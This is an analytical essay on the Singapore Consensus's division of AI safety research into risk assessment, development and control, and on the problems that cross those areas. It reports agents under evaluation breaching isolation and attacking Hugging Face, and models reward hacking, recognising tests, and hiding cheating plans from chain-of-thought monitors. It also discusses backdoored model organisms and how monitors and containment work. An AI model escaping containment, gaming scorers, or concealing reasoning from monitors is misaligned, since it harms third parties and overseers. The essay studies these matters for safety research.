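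Distillation means training one model to imitate another by learning from its answers. It is a common way to make small, cheap models, but it also lets an attacker copy abilities from a model whose weights are secret. A developer can try to detect people who are collecting answers for this purpose, or can generate answers that are less useful for training. Tegmark and colleagues report that current techniques cannot prevent large-scale distillation without making the model noticeably worse.

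To study honesty, researchers need to separate lies from mistakes. Tegmark and colleagues call a model dishonest when it states something it internally assesses as false, and incompetent when the assessment itself is wrong. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, can sometimes detect such an assessment. Where they can't, researchers can't apply the definition. Developers can reduce false statements by training on suitable data or having systems cite sources. Casper and Mindermann report that leading models now make fewer accidental false statements, but that researchers have also documented strategic dishonesty. For the biology chatbot, honesty can conflict with safety, since a truthful answer to a dangerous question is worse than a wrong one.

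Model editing aims to correct one fault, such as a tendency to flatter, by making a small, precise change to the model. It is more targeted than ordinary fine-tuning and could be more efficient, but in 2025 the available tools had limited effect and did not yet compete well with the alternatives.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

To discuss limiting dangerous capabilities, the Consensus uses a diagram from *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre. Three overlapping circles represent autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (skill at a task). Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Consensus defines as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, lies where all three overlap.

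| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Low | Low | High |
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
| Future self-driving car, better than any human driver | High | Low | High |
| AGI | High | High | High |

Tegmark and colleagues argue that systems with all three properties are the hardest to align or control, so a developer can reduce the danger by leaving one out. The developer can build a system that does little on its own initiative, restrict the subjects the system knows about, or limit how good it is at them. They give each option one sentence and list no open problems.

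The diagram suits loss of control better than misuse, because a chatbot that only answers questions has very little autonomy but could still help an attacker. Limiting its knowledge makes more sense, and one way to do that is machine unlearning, which suppresses a trained model's knowledge of a subject. Casper and Mindermann write that unlearning makes models safer but prevents some legitimate uses. In open-weight models, the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of further training on harmful material. A few dozen steps could defeat many safeguards in 2025, so this is an improvement, but it would not stop a determined attacker.

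### Guaranteed safety by design

Some researchers hope to design systems that provably meet their specification, or meet it with a known probability. Tegmark and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

In verifiable program synthesis, researchers extract an algorithm that a neural network has learned and turn it into formally verified code. This works only for knowledge that can be written as code. A physicist who discovers an algorithm for steering a rocket can usually program it, but she could not program how she recognises her mother. Since the code contains only part of what the network has learned, the method limits the system's capabilities.

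Another approach is to build a world model that represents how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings and is precise enough to support proofs. Such models could use probabilities for causes and effects or simplified physical laws, but they are hard to build. Engineers could also verify small components one at a time, starting with the hardware, and combine them into a larger system. A guarantee for only some of the components would still be useful, because people would have fewer parts to control actively.

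These methods are unlikely to prove that the chatbot will never help an attacker, because that proof would need a world model that covers what people do with its answers. They could more plausibly prove something about the surrounding software, for example that no answer can reach a user before the filter has checked it, though the filter could still make a mistake.

### Development: verification

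Robustness testing covers unfamiliar situations and deliberate attacks. In a black-box attack, the tester can only send inputs to the model. A grey-box attack uses the access a developer sells to customers, such as a fine-tuning service, and a white-box attack works on the internal weights. White-box tests matter most if the company plans to release the chatbot's weights, since attackers could then use white-box attacks too. Systems that pass these tests individually may still fail when they interact with other AI systems. Tegmark and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may not be safe among other self-driving cars. Such failures are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

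Formal verification gives a complete guarantee if its assumptions hold. Tegmark and colleagues would also accept quantitative limits on risk, like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Casper and Mindermann write that such methods still could not give strong assurances about the most advanced AI systems in 2026.

Mechanistic interpretability research studies how a model internally represents concepts and processes information. It might identify the part of a model that corresponds to deception, and it could check whether unlearning removed the chatbot's dangerous knowledge or only hid it. Tegmark and colleagues set researchers the goal of using interpretability to find flaws better than methods that look only at inputs and outputs do. Since then, some developers have begun to use it to evaluate safety and monitor deployed models, but Casper and Mindermann still find it unclear how often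 it beats simpler methods.

The Consensus groups several related methods with this. Explainability traces an output to features of the input, though current tools are often unreliable. Training data attribution traces a behaviour to the examples that produced it, so the chatbot's developer could use it to decide what to filter out next time. Other researchers read the reasoning a model writes out before answering, or study whether systems have goals.

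Researchers can test these safety methods on a model built with a known flaw. They call it a model organism, after the mice with induced diseases that medical researchers use to test treatments. For example, they can train a model to behave harmfully only when it sees a particular trigger, then check whether a safety method detects the flaw. The chatbot's developer could similarly hide a harmless piece of knowledge in a test model and see whether its evaluators find it. Outsiders can also use model organisms to audit a company's safety methods. Tegmark and colleagues cite a survey that found too little research of this kind.

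### Control

Once the chatbot is in use, its developer can monitor the questions, the answers, the model's written reasoning or its internal activity. The monitor might be a filter that blocks dangerous text, a log for later investigation, or a detector of unusual behaviour. A good monitor catches most problems without making the system slow or expensive.

A filter that looks at one question at a time may miss an attacker who splits a project across several questions. User monitoring can catch this by looking for patterns across conversations, although a careful attacker will use several accounts. It can also penalise safety researchers, who may send much the same questions as an attacker when they test the chatbot. Tegmark and colleagues therefore want methods with few false alarms. User monitoring has since had some success outside biology. Casper and Mindermann report that Anthropic detected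 and blocked an attempt in September 2025 to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models.

Developers can also make a system easier to monitor by dividing it into narrow components that have no information about each other. Overseers can then read the messages that pass between the components, and no single component has enough information to evade oversight. Tegmark and colleagues found little experimental research on how well this works.

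Monitoring is useful only if someone can act on what it finds. Switching a system off can be hard because it may run on many computers at once. Some systems also cannot just stop, such as a self-driving car, which has to hand over to something that can bring it to a safe halt. Override protocols replace a harmful output with a safe one or require a person to approve important decisions, which slows the system down. Tegmark and colleagues would like a numerical measure of how far a system is under meaningful human control.

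Hardware could help with both monitoring and intervention. Mechanisms in specialised chips might report who is running what, where and at what scale, and block any job that fails an authentication check. This could help countries verify that others are complying with an AI agreement. The main obstacle in 2025 was the engineering needed to build and install these mechanisms.

The Consensus treats very capable systems separately because they might actively resist control. Human overseers are limited because they think slowly and lose concentration. Research on scalable oversight tries to let weaker systems, or people with their help, supervise stronger ones. For example, the overseer might get more computing power, or two strong systems might debate while a weaker judge decides between them. Tegmark and colleagues warn that such methods may not work for systems far beyond human ability. They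 also discuss containment, which has to stop a dangerous system from escaping or being stolen, and corrigibility, which remains hard even in theory. Another proposal is a guardrail with no goals of its own, such as Bengio's "Scientist AI". It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action breaks the safety rules, and block the action if the risk was too high.

Ecosystem monitoring tracks AI models, content and hardware across society, including downloaded copies of a model that run without its developer's filters. Model provenance methods identify where a model came from, for example through a watermark in its weights, so investigators might trace a modified model to the original. Similar methods label AI-generated images and text, and others verify the identity of AI agents online. People can defeat many of these methods, but the Singapore Consensus compares them to fingerprints,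 which remain useful to the police even though criminals can avoid leaving them. It also calls for companies and countries to share records of serious incidents, as aircraft manufacturers do.

The control area ends with a paragraph on societal resilience. Tegmark and colleagues expect some harms from AI to cascade through society, so they call for research on strengthening economic, biological and information security infrastructure. They also want institutions to prepare for AI systems that act as autonomous entities, and incident responders to coordinate quickly. They don't name a specific defence against a biological attack. Casper and Mindermann later added the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which could stop an attacker even after a chatbot had helped them.

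## Where does development end and control begin?

The Singapore Consensus counts a safety method as development if developers apply it before deployment and as control if they apply it afterwards. This rule is hard to apply to current AI because it is not obvious what belongs to the system or when deployment happens.

### A filter and the edge of the system

Tegmark and colleagues use an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons to illustrate the first difficulty. The same filter, switched on at the same time, can belong to control or development, depending on what counts as the system. If the system is the language model alone, the filter belongs to control because it regulates the model from outside, as a thermostat regulates a heater. If the system is the whole product, the filter belongs to development because engineers design, build and test it along with the other parts.

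The example, from the caption to Figure 1 (a diagram of three overlapping circles), gives the wrong area numbers. Risk assessment is Area 1, development is Area 2 and control is Area 3, so the filter should be in Area 3 in the first case and Area 2 in the second. The Singapore Conference on AI's text dated 8 May 2025 prints "Area 2" and "Area 1". This is almost certainly a slip, because blocking a question does not assess a risk and the same caption numbers the areas correctly three sentences earlier. Both numbers are one too low, so the sentence may come from a draft in which development was Area 1 and control was Area 2. The 2026 edition no longer includes the example.

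Even with the numbers corrected, it's unclear whether the bioweapons filter belongs under development or control. The glossary in both editions lists content filters among the components of an AI system, so by that definition the filter belongs under development. But both editions discuss a very similar filter under control, one that checks a chatbot's answers for unsafe text before the user sees them. In their chapter on development, Bengio and colleagues also call content filters "external safeguards", because people who download an open-weight model can run it without them. They must mean external to the model, since their glossary puts filters inside the system.

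Where one draws the line between development and control affects what a safety test shows. Suppose a specification forbids a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen. The language model gives the explanation when testers ask it directly, but a filter catches the question when they use the finished product, so the model fails the test and the product passes. A company needs both results, because the product test shows what most users will see and the model test shows what happens if someone gets past the filter.

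Bengio and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst a model can do. Some evaluators therefore test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that make a model refuse, or make small changes to the model's weights. They are deliberately testing a more narrowly defined system than the product.

For AI agents, development extends further, because an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and environment as well as its model. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which agents were often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots. A developer who has trained a model to refuse such requests therefore can't assume that an agent built on it will refuse them too. Bengio and colleagues recommend that evaluators record the version of the system, its environment, the task, how they tried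 to bring out its abilities and what they counted as success, which lets readers tell which system passed.

Sandboxing, which confines an agent to a restricted environment so that its mistakes cannot spread, raises the same question as the filter. The nearest topic in the 2025 edition is containment, which Tegmark and colleagues put under control, among methods for systems that may resist their operators. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues put sandboxing under development, as a way to limit an agent's autonomy. They give the example of an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. Both placements are reasonable, because an engineer might well write the same software whether she is developing a product that has no access to the live code or controlling an agent she distrusts.

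### What counts as deployment

Neither glossary defines deployment, the other boundary. The two editions also describe the start of control in several ways, so whether control covers a finished model that its developer is still testing depends on the description used.

| Wording | Where it appears | Does control cover a finished model still under test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "after a system has been deployed" | Introduction, both editions | No |
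| "during and after deployment" | Chapter on development, both editions | No |
| "after it has been developed" | Chapter on control, both editions | Only if testing comes after development |
| "after it has been created" | Glossary, both editions | Yes |
| "a running system's behaviour" | Chapter on control, 2026 edition | Yes |

These differences matter mainly because months may pass between a model's training and its release. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months, the model ran on OpenAI's computers and people tested it. Research on monitoring it during that time would be control research according to the glossary, but not according to the introduction.

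Other bodies' definitions of the AI lifecycle rely less on a single dividing line. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised in 2024) lists planning and design, collecting and processing data, building or adapting models, testing and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. It adds that these phases often repeat and are "not necessarily sequential". An operator can decide to retire a system at any point during operation.

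The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) give a similar list in *ISO/IEC 22989* (2022), their joint standard on AI terminology. It runs from inception through design and development, verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring to retirement. It also includes re-evaluation and, for systems that keep learning while people use them, continuous validation. Such systems can change after they pass their tests, so their operators have to keep testing them.

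A second standard, *ISO/IEC 5338* (2023), describes the processes of an AI system's life. It builds on older systems and software engineering standards, which distinguish stages from processes. A stage is a period in a system's life, such as operation, while a process is a type of work, such as verification, that engineers can carry out in any stage and as often as needed. The Consensus, by contrast, ties verification and validation to the period before deployment.

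The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have a different purpose. They explain which companies have duties under the European Union's AI Act, and for which models. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run. Any further development by the provider, before or after the model is put on the market, belongs to the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. This stops a provider from claiming that every update is a new product with new duties, or that its duties ended with the first release.

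The Commission's definition suits a regulator better than a research agenda. Its starting point is too late to include the choice of training data, which Bengio and colleagues consider one of the most promising places to prevent dangerous capabilities. But it handles release well, because a release has legal consequences for the provider without marking the end of development.

### Deployment inside the company

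A company can use an AI system internally long before offering it to customers. Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and her colleagues examined this practice in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They define "internal deployment" as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use their most advanced future systems internally first, and they found little sign of any governance during that period.

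They are most concerned about two outcomes. In the first, a company automates AI research with a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from its developers' intentions. The system might then influence the design or training of its successors, and its developers could lose control before any outsider knew it existed. In the second, a small group inside a company gains great power from systems that nobody else has, and nobody outside notices. Both outcomes are hypothetical, but they show why a safeguard that starts at public release could come too late.

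Bengio and colleagues cite this work in the 2026 Consensus. They write that developers use their most capable models internally first, without external oversight, and that in 2026 this use extends across whole organisations. Companies use the models to develop new models and to automate safety tests, which may make it harder for their own staff to tell whether oversight works. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that do the overseeing.

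It is hard to tell from the dates in the introduction whether such a model is in development or under control. Employees rely on it every day, so their company has deployed it, but the company may still be training it and has not decided whether to sell it. A researcher who studies how to monitor it is working on a system that is both deployed and unfinished.

Bengio and colleagues discuss automated AI research mainly under societal resilience, in a section on monitoring the AI ecosystem, rather than under development or control. They want better measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, such as how researchers divide work between people and machines, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and whether automated safety work keeps pace with automated capabilities work. They also suggest secure infrastructure that would let authorities learn about internal uses that meet a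 regulatory threshold.

This placement makes sense for a government, whose problem as an outsider is that it can't see what is happening. It is less helpful to the company, which needs to limit what the model can reach, watch what it does and be able to stop it. The control chapter covers all three. Someone at the company who looked up internal deployment in the 2026 edition would find advice on informing society before advice on managing the model, though the edition helpfully links the two passages with cross-references.

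### Training after release

Training also continues after release. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept training and updating it. An update in April 2025 made the model excessively sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

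In the Consensus's terms, OpenAI gathered information from a deployed system, used it to develop the system further, assessed the result, deployed it and then intervened. Within about a year of its first release, the product had gone through every area at least twice. The fault came from using monitoring data in development. Users' ratings are useful for monitoring a chatbot, but training on them can reward flattery.

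A person still decided when to release each version of GPT-4o, but a system that learns continuously would change without anyone making that decision. The Singapore Consensus encourages research on systems that keep adapting as a user's preferences change, which it lists under specification, the first step of development. If researchers succeed, that step would continue for as long as anyone used the system. Verification would have to continue too, as the ISO and IEC standard recognises, because the system might have changed since it was last tested.

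Other companies can also train a model after its release. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model if the change is large enough. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A modification below that level doesn't change the original provider's duties. The same fine-tuning run can therefore be part of development for the company that does it and part of ecosystem monitoring for the original developer.

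### An attack during an evaluation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the attack in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026).

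The agents were being evaluated on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI established that its agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them.

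The harm therefore came before release, during risk assessment. The evaluation needed what control research studies: a barrier the agents could not cross, a monitor that would detect any crossing, and a way to shut them all down. OpenAI identified the agents as the likely attackers a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim made it public, so the monitoring was too slow. Yet a strict reading of the dates in the Consensus would leave control research with nothing to contribute, because the agents had not yet reached the stage at which control begins.

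Tests of dangerous capabilities are especially likely to cause this problem. To find out whether an agent can break into computers, evaluators have to encourage it to try, and the better they bring out the capability, the more they need to contain the agent. Similarly, a microbiologist who grows a dangerous virus to measure how easily it spreads needs a secure laboratory during the measurement, however carefully she plans to store the virus afterwards.

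Neither edition's chapter on risk assessment treats containing a system under test as its own research topic. Both chapters have a section on secure infrastructure for evaluations, but that infrastructure is mainly meant to protect the developer's secrets from the testers and the tests from the developer. It stops people from taking the model, but preventing the July attack would have required infrastructure to contain the model itself.

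The 2026 edition comes closer. It recommends, in discussing evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise a test), that evaluators monitor for suspicious behaviour and design controls that future systems will find hard to evade. Its control chapter reports that AI systems' habit of finding loopholes in evaluations has become a leading concern among evaluation designers. If METR is right about the agents' interest in the scorer, the July attack was an extreme case of this habit. But the report presents loopholes mainly as a threat to the test result, while the July attack harmed a company that had no part in the test.

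### A safety case before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases earlier in the lifecycle, before the frontier training runs that produce the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Tegmark and colleagues discuss safety cases in the chapter on risk assessment and again under verification. They write that a safety case requires assessing the system's full life cycle and all of its safety techniques together.

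Before training, the developer has no finished system to assess. It can test earlier models and forecast what the new one will be able to do, but Tegmark and colleagues warn that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after deployment. A safety case that relied on the forecast alone would be weak. It would also need to argue that the developer could contain and stop the model even if the forecast were wrong.

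The developer can support that argument before the model exists, because the barriers and monitors can be built first. Engineers can attack them with earlier models or have an outside team try to break them. Tegmark and colleagues also suggest formally verifying containment measures, which means proving that they meet a precise specification. The proof would cover the software around the model, which is much easier to specify than the behaviour of a large neural network. It would still depend on assumptions, such as that no employee opens a connection the specification forbids.

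A safety case written before training would thus depend heavily on control research. A plan that followed the order of the chapters would put this research third. The proposal also goes beyond the European Commission's definition, under which a model's lifecycle begins only with the large pre-training run.

### Stages as kinds of work

Tegmark and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. They acknowledge "interesting overlaps" between the areas, which they drew as overlapping circles rather than as steps. They also say that their definitions only explain how they use the terms, and they don't claim that these definitions are better than anyone else's. The filter that seems to expose a flaw in their scheme is their own example of two areas overlapping.

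The Singapore Consensus's statement of goals suggests a way to read the scheme that avoids most of the difficulties. It sorts research into the challenges of creating trustworthy systems, evaluating their risks, and monitoring and intervening after deployment. The first two are kinds of work that aren't tied to a particular time. Without the words "after deployment", all three would be kinds of work that people could do at any time, like the processes in the ISO and IEC standards.

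On this reading, the engineers who design and train the bioweapons filter do development work, while the staff who watch what it blocks and suspend suspicious accounts do control work. It no longer matters whether the filter is part of the system. The reading also fits the July attack, when OpenAI needed control work during an assessment, and internal deployment, when a company needs to develop and control a model at the same time.

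The wording of the 2026 edition makes this reading harder to defend. Its summary of the four areas describes development as methods "applied before a system has been deployed" and control as tools for use after deployment. The corresponding sentence in the 2025 edition placed development in "the system development phase", which left more room for overlap. A safety team that took the newer wording literally could put off monitoring and shutdown work until launch and run its most dangerous tests without either. Bengio and colleagues surely don't intend this, since they recommend monitoring during evaluations, but that recommendation appears well after the summary.

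Sorting by kind of work also has a practical advantage, as research on chains of thought (the reasoning that some models write out before they answer) shows. Tegmark and colleagues treated this research as a form of interpretability, under development. A year later, Bengio and colleagues moved it to control. The reasoning can be useful in both areas, since a developer can read it to check a model before release or to catch misbehaviour afterwards. However, it does not always show how the model reached its answer. In one set of experiments, the written reasoning presented answers as the result of logic when the models had used a hint they should have ignored, such as the correct option always being "B".

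A developer who catches a model planning to cheat can train the model to stop, which is development work, or leave the model alone and keep watching, which is control work. Training is meant to fix the source of the problem, but Tegmark and colleagues report that the model that wrote "let's hack" responded to such training by hiding its plans and continued to make them. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that using a monitor's output to train a system risks making the monitor less reliable. A developer may therefore have to keep at least one monitor out of training from the first run onwards.

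## Which problems does the division split between areas?

Most AI risks involve more than one area of the Singapore Consensus, and this usually does no harm. For example, testers who find a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards can send it to the engineers, who can train the model to refuse it. The two teams can work separately as long as they share their results. Separate work becomes a problem when one team's methods change what another team's results mean.

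The division splits a problem if its cause, the evidence for it and its remedy fall in different areas and no heading covers how they interact. The second condition matters more, because a funder or a new researcher will look under the headings for work that needs doing. By these criteria, the 2026 edition splits both evaluation awareness and reward hacking. Written reasoning is a borderline case, and the edition deals fairly well with open-weight models.

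### Evaluation awareness

Developers use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, but a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. It might also behave worse if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests when asked to. The work came from LASR Labs, a research programme, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions and chatbot conversations. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

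The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. Among Anthropic's models, AUROC rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, but Haiku is also Anthropic's line of small models, so size may explain part of the increase.

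Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They assume the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. They also found that the scores depended partly on which model had written the answers. When six models judged real conversations, all six rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Differences between the writing models explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally they would have explained none.

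Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied how often models show awareness of being tested when nobody asks them about it. They gave six open-weight models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and collected three responses to each. Another model then scored each response for signs of this awareness. Depending on the model, between 0.17% and 6.10% of responses showed any sign of it, and most signs were weak or ambiguous.

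They also built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In every model, the probe could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The models therefore seem to represent the difference internally much more often than they mention it. The probe and the written responses barely agreed on individual prompts, with a correlation below 0.19. (The probe may respond partly to style, since a benchmark question reads differently from a casual chat.)

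The study also offers evidence that training contributes to evaluation awareness. Heidari and colleagues compared versions of Olmo 3, an open-weight model, from successive stages of training. The probe worked on the base model. It worked considerably better after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and its performance changed little after that. The written responses are weaker evidence than the probe results. Signs of awareness in them became more common, rising from 0.9% to 6.1% in the larger of two models, but the increase came entirely from weak or ambiguous signs, while clearer ones fell from 0.53% to 0.13%.

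Li and colleagues cite a much larger change that Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that possibility in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's third-party summary of that model's system card. These rates are not comparable with one another or with the Olmo figures, since they count different things on different prompts.

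It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic judged that it had only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8, but considered it a trend worth watching. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering the internal activity associated with awareness. Apollo Research concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence about the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

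The obvious remedy is to make tests look like real use, which requires records of real use. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last answer and having another model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remain even when the new model rewrites the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations with models from the new model's family where possible. A developer can collect those only after releasing such a model, so testing its next model well depends on monitoring the previous one.

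Evaluation awareness involves every area of the 2026 edition. Training contributes to it, it weakens risk assessment, and better tests need records of how models are used, which the edition discusses under societal resilience as a way to study AI's effects on society. The edition covers evaluation awareness in Section 1.1, on evaluations, and at the start of the control chapter. It also directs readers to Section 1.5, on secure access for outside testers, but that section does not mention the problem. The development chapter does not mention it either, so a researcher studying which training methods make models better at recognising tests would have no section to work from.

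### Written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is useful for verification before release and for monitoring afterwards, but the 2026 edition places research on it only in the control area.

Both uses depend on what the developer does during training. Suppose a monitor reads a model's reasoning and flags 90 of every 100 harmful actions. The developer then trains the model with a penalty for every flag, and the number of flags falls to five. The model may have stopped doing harm, or it may act as before but write reasoning the monitor doesn't flag. The penalty depends only on the flags, so training rewards both outcomes equally. The developer can't tell which has happened by counting flags, and the monitor may now miss most of what it used to catch.

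In this example, a development method has damaged a control method. It may also have damaged verification, because evaluators who check the next version will read the same kind of text. The order in which the Consensus presents its areas hides this dependence. If a company finishes training before it considers monitoring, the training may already have made its monitor useless.

One solution is the "practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought", which Anthropic refers to in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer that does this gives up a chance to correct faults that the reasoning reveals, so the practice is worthwhile only if the reasoning is useful to monitors. Before they start, the engineers who design the training therefore need to learn from control research whether it is.

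The answer can differ between models. Anthropic found that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 reflected the model's later actions well. But Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Claude Mythos 5, describes the reasoning of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. If models keep changing this way, monitoring staff will have to ask for readable reasoning while a model is still in training.

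Written reasoning also provides much of the evidence about evaluation awareness. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than Opus 4.5 did. But Anthropic added that further analysis suggested Opus 4.6 could often recognise a test without mentioning it. thezvi predicted that later Opus models would recognise tests better and mention it less, partly because recognition would become automatic.

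The second half of that prediction has not clearly come true. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than other recent models. Another of Anthropic's measures showed the opposite, but the company seemed confident that it was wrong. Anthropic also reported a significant rise for Claude Sonnet 5. Without a reliable way to tell what a model recognises but doesn't write down, it's hard to know whether a rise is bad news or just more candid reasoning.

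Written reasoning is a borderline case because the 2026 edition does warn about how training affects it, but the warning is in the control chapter (Section 3.1). An engineer who read only the development chapter would learn how to train a model for safety, but not that some of that training can make the monitor less effective.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, or following a specification too literally, starts as a development problem. It also affects risk assessment, because a test's scoring rule is a specification too. When a model exploits the scoring rule of a coding test, its score measures its skill at finding loopholes, which its developer may mistake for programming skill.

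A small example comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark of how well AI agents find information online. Anthropic corrected its published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection program found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. The program flagged three more answers in single-agent tests, and marking them as wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It flagged 11 more in multi-agent tests. When Anthropic reran those problems without the leaked answers, the model still solved eight, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

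An error of a quarter of a percentage point would hardly change anyone's decision, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. But the size of the error is known only for answers that the program caught. The program is a monitor, so Anthropic used a method from control to correct a result from risk assessment. The 2026 edition recommends watching for suspicious behaviour during tests, but it proposes no research on how evaluators should use monitors to correct their results.

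Reward hacking also combines with evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues cite the BrowseComp case as an example of a model exploiting its knowledge that a task was a test. They also cite research on OpenAI's o3, which began to reason about being tested during reinforcement learning meant only to improve its capabilities. Anthropic observed that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its answers would be graded. Training by reward naturally encourages this, since a model that predicts the grader well tends to score well.

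A loophole in a test can then harm development, because engineers often choose between two training methods by comparing the test scores of the resulting models. They may prefer the method that produced the model that was better at exploiting the loophole, and use it again for the next model. Better tests would help, and so would research on why some training methods produce more of this behaviour than others.

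In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues came closer to treating reward hacking as one problem. They discussed reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the oversight that produces its score, and reported early examples in language models. They also explained, at the end of their section on specification, that specification overlaps with the control of very capable systems. The 2026 edition leaves out both points. It covers reward hacking as a fault of specification in one chapter and the resulting damage to tests in another.

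Deception and goal misgeneralisation are split between the same areas. The 2026 edition discusses strategic dishonesty under design, tests of deceptive capabilities under risk assessment, and, under verification, ways to detect deception inside a model. Goal misgeneralisation, which has no heading in either edition, occurs when a model learns a goal that fits its training but differs from what the developer intended. It arises during development but may not show until the deployed model meets an unfamiliar situation.

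### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of the methods in the control chapter, such as monitoring users and switching the model off. It therefore has to do more before release, mainly through its choice of training data, and society has to do more afterwards.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, provides the best evidence that filtering training data can help models resist harmful fine-tuning. It is the source of the tenfold gain in resistance that Casper and Mindermann report. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, after filtering out text about subjects related to biological threats for some of them. They then fine-tuned the models on that kind of text, as an attacker might. The filtered models showed substantial resistance to as many as 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, on 300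 million tokens (fragments of text). The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is a strong result for an open-weight safeguard, but it has two limits. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry out an attack. They also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right documents might therefore still get help from the model, and society would need other defences against that attacker, such as screening DNA orders.

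Developers also have to decide what to filter from the pre-training data before they can test the model. If they discover a dangerous capability in the finished model, they can add a filter to its chatbot within days, but removing the relevant material from the pre-training data would mean training the model again. Bengio and colleagues recommend testing the finished model after deliberately harmful fine-tuning, but they report that few developers do so.

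Tests of closed models could also help society prepare. The 2026 edition estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If a closed model shows a dangerous new skill, governments may have only that long before anyone can download a similar model that lacks effective safeguards. Bengio and colleagues nearly make this point about cyberattacks when they expect the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview to spread within months.

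The 2026 edition handles open-weight models better than the other three problems. Its section on building safer open-weight models (2.2.5) covers training data, the removal of dangerous knowledge and tests for tampering. It also refers readers to the chapter on societal resilience and states that open-weight models will spread regardless of what developers do. The 2025 edition had only a paragraph on tampering, which referred readers to the section on ecosystem monitoring.

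How much society has to prepare depends on how well the developer's safeguards resist tampering, and a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should consider both. The edition acknowledges that some models might be too dangerous to publish, but it still doesn't propose research on how to compare the strength of the safeguards with the state of society's defences.

### Do cross-references repair the splits?

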